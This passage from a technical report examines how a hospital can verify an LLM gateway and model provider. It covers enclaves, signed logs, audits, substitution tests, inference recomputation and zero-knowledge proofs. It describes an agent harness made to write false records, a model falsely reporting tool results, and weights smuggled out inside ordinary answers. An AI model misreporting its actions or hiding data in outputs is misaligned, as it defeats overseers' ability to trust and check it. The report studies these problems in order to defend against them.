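| Credential or signature checked inside the enclave | Not without stealing the credential or the signing key |
| Key release tied to the gateway | Not unless it runs the key service or can edit its policy |

The last two rows assume that the enclave hardware is sound and that the gateway runs on a machine the host operator doesn't control. If the cloud company hosts the gateway too, it can take the signing key from the gateway's memory.

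Without an enclave of its own, a gateway can prove only that it holds a certain key. Its signature shows that a request passed through the broker's gateway, but not that the name filter was on. If the gateway received only ciphertext, it can't have checked the content.

### Reasons to keep the gateway separate

Keeping the gateway outside the model's enclave keeps a lot of code away from the weights. A gateway parses requests from strangers and often connects to databases and billing systems. If it shared the enclave, a bug in its billing code could expose the weights and every note. Reviewers would also have to check all of the gateway's code as strictly as they check the model's loader.

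The hospital can also change its rules without changing the model's measurement. If its filter misses a new format of patient number, staff can fix the pattern the same afternoon, and nobody has to approve a new reference value. The model's loader may rarely need to change. Frequent changes make expected measurements hard to manage by hand. Edgeless Systems advised customers against doing so in its documentation, because it was updating its service continuously.

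A separate filter can go on protecting patients when the enclave hardware fails. If an attacker extracts notes from the model's enclave, notes without names do less damage. A simple calculation shows how much the filter's position matters. Let *e* be the chance that somebody reads a given note by breaking the enclave, *g* the chance that somebody reads it at the broker, and *m* the chance that the filter misses the patient's name. If the three are independent, the chance that the name gets out is

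- *m* × *e* if the hospital filters the note before encrypting it;
- *g* + (1 − *g*) × *m* × *e* if the broker decrypts and filters it;
- *e* if the broker sees only ciphertext and nobody filters it.

With invented values of 2% for *e* and *g* and 10% for *m*, the results are 0.2%, 2.2% and 2%. At these values, a broker that reads notes to protect them leaves the hospital slightly worse off than having no filter. The calculation leaves out break-ins at the hospital, which holds the full records anyway. It also treats a note without a name as harmless, although a rare diagnosis and a date can identify someone.

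Separation also gives the hospital a choice of vendors, since one gateway can serve models from several providers. But the gateway has to be able to interpret each provider's evidence, and according to Phala, providers prove different things in different formats. Adding a provider may therefore take more work than adding its address to a list.

Finally, when the hospital's security staff run the gateway themselves, they can feed it test notes, read its logs and investigate suspicious requests. Enclaves are designed to block much of this inspection by disabling the debugging tools that would let an outsider follow the program.

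### Reasons not to separate them

The main objection is that the gateway has no attestation. If it decrypts notes, an administrator could switch off the name filter for an hour without changing any measurement. The hospital would check the model cryptographically but rely on contracts and audits for the gateway, so an attacker would naturally target the gateway.

The hospital also has to trust two sets of operators, which can fail in different ways. A broker that reads notes has to hire honest administrators and keep intruders out. The model's enclave depends on the chip maker's design and on reviewed code. Good security at one doesn't make up for bad security at the other, because both handle the same plaintext. An outage at either stops the service.

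A hospital can remove the broker from this list by running the gateway itself, but that would not make every hospital safer. For a small clinic with one part-time administrator and a server months behind on updates, a well-run broker could be the smaller risk, even without attestation.

Much of the objection no longer applies if the gateway sees only ciphertext. A dishonest operator can then still refuse service or misuse metadata, but can't read a note or secretly rewrite it. The drawback is that the hospital has to do its own content checks.

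## What can a gateway prove if no trusted hardware is used?

A broker that runs its gateway on an ordinary server can prove that nobody has changed a record since the broker signed it. With more effort, a model's owner can prove which model produced an answer. Neither can prove with software that nobody read the hospital's note on the way.

Leaving the hardware out opens six questions:

- Which gateway code ran? The broker can publish one program and run another.
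- Was it altered after review? An administrator can switch off the name filter for an hour and then restore it.
- Did every request pass through it? An enclave does little to answer this either, but the hospital still needs to know.
- Who could have used its signing key? An administrator who can read the server's memory can copy the key and sign anything with it.
- Which model answered? The broker could have used a cheaper one, and so could the provider.
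- Who could read the data? The gateway holds plaintext, so its administrators and any intruder could.

### Signed and hash-chained logs

A gateway can sign its log entries and link them in a hash chain, as KNOX does, so that any later edit breaks the chain. An outsider can't repair the chain without the signing key, but the broker holds that key and can rewrite entries undetected until it gives the latest hash to someone else. If the hospital receives that hash every evening, it can detect any later change to that day's entries.

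The hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on harnesses, the programs that run AI agents, call tools for them and record what happened. They added a hash chain to the records of a harness called aider, then made aider write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

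Records can also be wrong when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, it lost material in this or a similar way 19 times. PayPal's earlier gateway had a similar fault when its queue filled up.

Careful reading is a poor defence against altered records. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, the best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

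Comparing the record with a separate log worked much better. This log was written outside the harness and contained the messages between the harness and the model. In one test, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the separate log exactly, which suggests that a provider could keep this log.

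The hospital could use this method without any enclave. It already has the notes it sent, and the provider could give it a list of hashes, one for each request that arrived from the broker. Comparing the two would show whether the broker changed anything it shouldn't have. The list might also include requests on the hospital's account that never went through the gateway. But the method needs the provider's cooperation, and it fails if the provider and the broker collude. Neither record would show whether the broker had kept a copy of a note.

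Signatures are more useful when the party under suspicion doesn't hold the key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent signs a receipt for every tool call. If the model claims that a search returned five results and the receipt records three, the software detects the false claim. This works because the model can't sign receipts. Receipts wouldn't protect the hospital from a dishonest operator, because the operator could sign false ones.

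### Signed API responses

*AEX* extends signed records to requests that pass through several companies. It adds a signed field to the response and calls it an "attestation", although no trusted hardware is involved. The signer, or issuer, can be the model provider or a gateway.

The issuer signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the complete response. The client chooses whether the request hash covers the whole request, all but certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, the hash also covers which of those fields were missing, so a gateway can't add one without detection. The client can include a nonce, which makes it harder for an outsider to guess the request from its hash. The client can also mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't sign should return an error.

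When an answer arrives in pieces, the issuer links the hashes of the pieces in a chain like KNOX's, starting from the hash of the request. The signature on the chain's final value comes with the last piece, so a missing signature shows that somebody cut the answer short.

Suppose the broker removes the patient's name from a note, and later collects the provider's streamed answer into a single reply. AEX links the steps like this:

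1. The broker signs a receipt that connects the hash of the original note to the hash of the edited one.
2. The provider signs a receipt that connects the request to the hash of its own answer.
3. The broker signs another receipt that connects the provider's answer to the repackaged reply.
4. The broker checks these receipts, includes them in the final record and signs it.

The hospital recomputes the hashes of the note it sent and the reply it received, verifies every signature, and checks that each receipt starts where the previous one ended. It can do this without seeing the edited note, so it learns only that the broker declared an edit under a named policy. The edited note might still contain the patient's name. If the broker's rule always gives the same result for the same note and the hospital has a copy of the rule, the hospital could presumably repeat the edit and compare hashes.

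The provider's signature stops the broker from passing off another model's answer as the provider's. It doesn't stop the provider from running a cheaper model, because AEX proves nothing about the model's weights. The signature also can't reveal hidden prompts. The hospital has to decide which issuers to trust, because a valid signature from a dishonest issuer proves only that the issuer signed.

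Verification took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in a prototype with a simulated provider, so speed isn't an obstacle. Adoption is a bigger problem, since Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signs even its tool calls.

### Outside audits

An auditor can investigate most of the six questions directly. They can compare the program on the broker's server with the reviewed source, find out who has access to the signing key, and read the firewall rules. They can also look for other routes to the model, which attestation of the gateway would not reveal. Audits are valuable even when a service uses enclaves. Trail of Bits found flaws in WhatsApp's system that its attestation would not have detected.

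The main weakness of an audit is that the auditor sees the gateway only on the day of the visit. If the filter is off for a fraction *f* of the time, and the auditor makes *n* surprise checks at random times, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the broker switches the filter off for one hour a week, twelve surprise checks have a 7% chance of finding it off. The change might show up later in the logs, but the broker writes them and could leave it out.

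The company that hosts the broker's server could watch it continuously. Ansari discusses a proposal for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. They could, for example, record which software image a customer started. But Ansari warns that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy. A cloud company that inspected the gateway's memory would also become another party that could read the notes.

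### Testing which model answered

A customer can try to detect a substituted model from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated several such tests against providers who try to avoid detection.

In one test, the auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. The measure of difference is

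average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Similarity here is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test reports a substitution if its result is larger than randomly reshuffling the answers would usually produce.

The test could sometimes detect that a provider had compressed a large model's weights, a common way to save money. But when the provider used the compressed version for only 20% of requests, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it did for an honest provider. It performed poorly on smaller models even when every answer came from the compressed version.

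Other tests were no better at detecting compression. Classifiers trained to tell original models from compressed ones were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Standard exams didn't help much either, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its compressed version scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the original model.

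Log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model, give a stronger signal. Cai and colleagues found that they change even when the model is compressed, though they also vary somewhat with the hardware and software. A gateway can use them only if the provider releases them, and in March 2025 four of the eleven services that the team listed released none.

Later tests are designed to handle more realistic cases. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) allows for a provider who decides whether to substitute based on the prompt or the customer's past requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text and is designed to avoid flagging honest providers. That is difficult because an honest provider may also change the answers by using a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness) or adding its own system prompt.

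Both tests compare the service with a copy of the advertised model that the auditor runs, so the hospital could use them for an open-weight model but not for a proprietary one.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can also check individual answers, using a method described in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, a second machine should pick nearly the same tokens. Small rounding differences between machines occasionally change a choice, so the checker measures how plausible each token is instead of requiring an exact match.

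Checking an answer takes less work than generating it because the model can process the finished text in a single pass, typically at 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating it token by token. The checks run on a separate, trusted server, so the main servers can stay fast.

One method is designed to catch an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary answers. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the information an intruder could hide to under 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

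*TOPLOC* describes a related method in which the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker repeats the calculations and compares fingerprints. The method made no errors in its developers' tests, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that a provider could still write any text it liked, run it through the real model afterwards and submit the matching fingerprint.

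The checker needs the weights, the full prompt and, for Rinberg's method, the seed. Song notes in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that a customer of a closed model never has all of these. The provider could run the checks itself or let an auditor run them, but the auditor would then read the hospital's notes.

Recomputation suits the gateway's own rules better. If the name filter always gives the same output for the same note, the hospital can run a copy on a random sample of notes and compare the results with the provider's hashes of what it received. If the broker mishandles 1% of notes, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The broker mustn't know in advance which notes the hospital will check. A filter that uses a language model would be harder to recompute exactly, because of the same rounding differences.

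### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A model owner could publish a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them, and attach a proof to each answer. The hospital could then verify that those weights produced the answer, without needing a copy of the model or having to trust a chip maker.

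These proofs used to be impractically slow for large models. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues put the time for Llama 2 at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, but it had fallen substantially by late 2026.

| System | Model | What it proved | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | Inference with 16 tokens of context | 526 s | Processor, 32 threads |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One complete inference | 388 s | Not stated |
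| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 s | One GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B parameters | Windows of 1,024 tokens | About 111 tokens per second | One H100 |

The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and the zkLLM figure from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The other two come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The systems prove different things on different machines, so the table shows the general trend but can't be used to rank them.

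Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. At public GPU prices, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A hospital that sent 1,000 such requests a day would pay $64 for proofs, and much less if it asked for proofs of only a random sample. Each of these proofs is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

Sable has two serious drawbacks. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable also proves inference only for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary inference varies between machines, so the provider has to serve that version. On one text collection, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions.

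FlashProve, developed by Anthropic, hides the weights, and its proofs are much smaller, at about 18.8 megabytes per request. But Solberg reports that by default each proof checks only one token, and that the random choice of tokens isn't checked. FlashProve also requires a whole-number version of the model. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

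Song proposes proving only a random sample of the calculations, which would let the provider keep its normal software. If at least half of the calculations are wrong, the chance that 105 random samples miss all the wrong ones is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of getting such an answer accepted.

At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the work on every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass the checks. Reducing this tolerance to 10% would raise the number of samples across the three kinds of check from 315 to 2,073, and the amount of proving work by a factor of about 6.6. The design is also at an early stage. One reported proof, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU, and the argument that this version does not leak secret information is unfinished.

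All of these systems prove how a model calculated its answer, but none covers the gateway in front of it. A broker could in principle prove that it had applied a simple filter correctly, which should take far less computation than proving a language model's calculation. But the broker would need the note in plaintext to produce the proof, and the proof would not show that it had deleted its copy.

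### Which method answers which question

| Question | Signed log | AEX | Outside audit | Substitution test | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which gateway code ran? | No | No | On the day of the visit | No | Shows whether sampled outputs fit the published rules | Only if the broker also proves its rules |
| Was it altered after review? | No | No | Sometimes | No | If the change affects a sampled request | Only if the broker also proves its rules |
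| Did every request pass through it? | Partly, if the provider's records are available | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Who could have used its signing key? | No | No | Shows who had access | No | No | No |
| Which model answered? | The broker's word | The provider's word | Partly, if the provider allows it | Sometimes, for open-weight models | Yes, for sampled answers | Yes, for a supported version of the model |
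| Who could read the data? | No | No | Shows who had access | No | No, and the checker reads it too | No |

The methods work better together. With AEX signatures from the provider and recomputation of the filter, the hospital could detect most changes a broker made to its requests and answers. No combination can show whether the broker copied a note, because copying leaves the request and the answer unchanged.

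### Tying a software record to a measured machine

An intermediate step between software records and an enclave is to tie a signed record to hardware evidence about the machine that produced it, as Sokolov (2026) proposes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. The record, which he calls an action evidence package, covers what an AI agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. The hardware evidence follows the RATS architecture described earlier.

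The hardware here is a TPM, the security component mentioned earlier, which can keep a running hash of the software a machine loads. Each time the machine loads a component with hash *m*, the TPM updates a register:

*R*new = H(*R*old, *m*).

The final value depends on every component and on their order. The TPM can then sign its registers in a quote, using a key that it holds. In Sokolov's design, the quote also covers a fresh nonce from the verifier and a hash of the recorded outcome, so nobody can attach the quote to a different outcome.

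The verifier gives two separate verdicts. It uses the record and the policy to classify the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the attestation quote to classify the machine as attested, contested or expired. If the action is authorised but the machine is contested, the record appears to comply with the policy, but the machine wasn't running what the operator claimed.

Sokolov tried four cases:

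- A correct machine with a fresh nonce came out as attested.
- When he changed the value that stood for the model, the machine came out as contested.
- When he reused an old quote with a new nonce, it came out as expired.
- When he paired a false outcome with a genuine quote, the check failed.

The test used a software imitation of a TPM, a simplified verifier, a made-up record and a placeholder instead of a hash of real model weights. Sokolov therefore claims only that the protocol can work and leaves a test on real hardware for later.

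A broker could use the same method for its gateway without moving it into an enclave. If the TPM measured both the program and its rules, the quote would help show which code the machine loaded and whether it differed from the reviewed version. But the gateway would still hold plaintext in ordinary memory, where an administrator could read it. An attacker could also change the running program without changing the registers. And the gateway would still write the record, so the quote would show where an entry came from but not that it was complete.

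Sokolov says that hardware adds evidence from below the software the operator controls, but that it "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The hospital would have to trust the hardware vendor's endorsements, the verifier's independence, the supply chain and everyone's key management.

### When leaving the hardware out makes sense

If a company runs its own gateway, as PayPal does, an attestation report would only confirm which program the company installed, and its deployment records should already show that. The company can require two people's approval for each change and send the logs to a server where the gateway's administrators can't edit them. An enclave would still help if an intruder took over the host, but ordinary controls deal with much of the risk.

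Enclaves also create work and dependencies that such a company may not want. Its engineers have to maintain reference values, check reports and debug programs they can't easily inspect. The company also depends on a chip maker's keys and firmware, and TEE.fail showed that attackers can extract some of those keys. Song notes that attestation ties a service to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

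The benefit is also smaller when the model provider reads every request anyway. This was the case with the four vendors in Ansari's survey, none of which offered attested inference through its model API. Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the most robust defence against model substitution, but say the primary barrier is getting providers to adopt them.

### When somebody else has to rely on the operator

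This defence depends on the operator and the relying party being the same organisation. The hospital can't see the broker's approval process, so it can't tell whether two people approved a change. If the broker's managers are dishonest, its internal controls protect the broker rather than the hospital. Audits and signed answers reduce the hospital's risk, but it still has to take the broker's word that nobody copies the notes.

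A regulator has a similar problem when a company is required to run an audited model with a safety filter. Sokolov points out that if somebody modifies the host to disable the filter, the company's records can still be complete and correctly signed but wrong about what ran. Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty governance mechanisms in his survey relied on technology already in commercial use, but that readiness depends on cooperation from the company running the model. He rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

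*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers how AI developers could prove that they are keeping an agreement. This is hardest between rival countries. Within one country, a cloud company might check for everyone, but rival countries may not agree on anyone they would allow to look so closely at their AI programmes. Software alone can't substitute for a trusted inspector because its owner can easily modify or replace it. The paper's software-based option therefore uses TEEs to provide evidence of what ran.

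Rivals can't fully rely on current TEEs either, because each side owns its machines and can attack them physically. Petrie and Aarne propose an open-source processor that monitors AI chips from inside a tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that if manufacturers built the processor into the AI chips themselves, replacing the older chips used for the most advanced AI would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.
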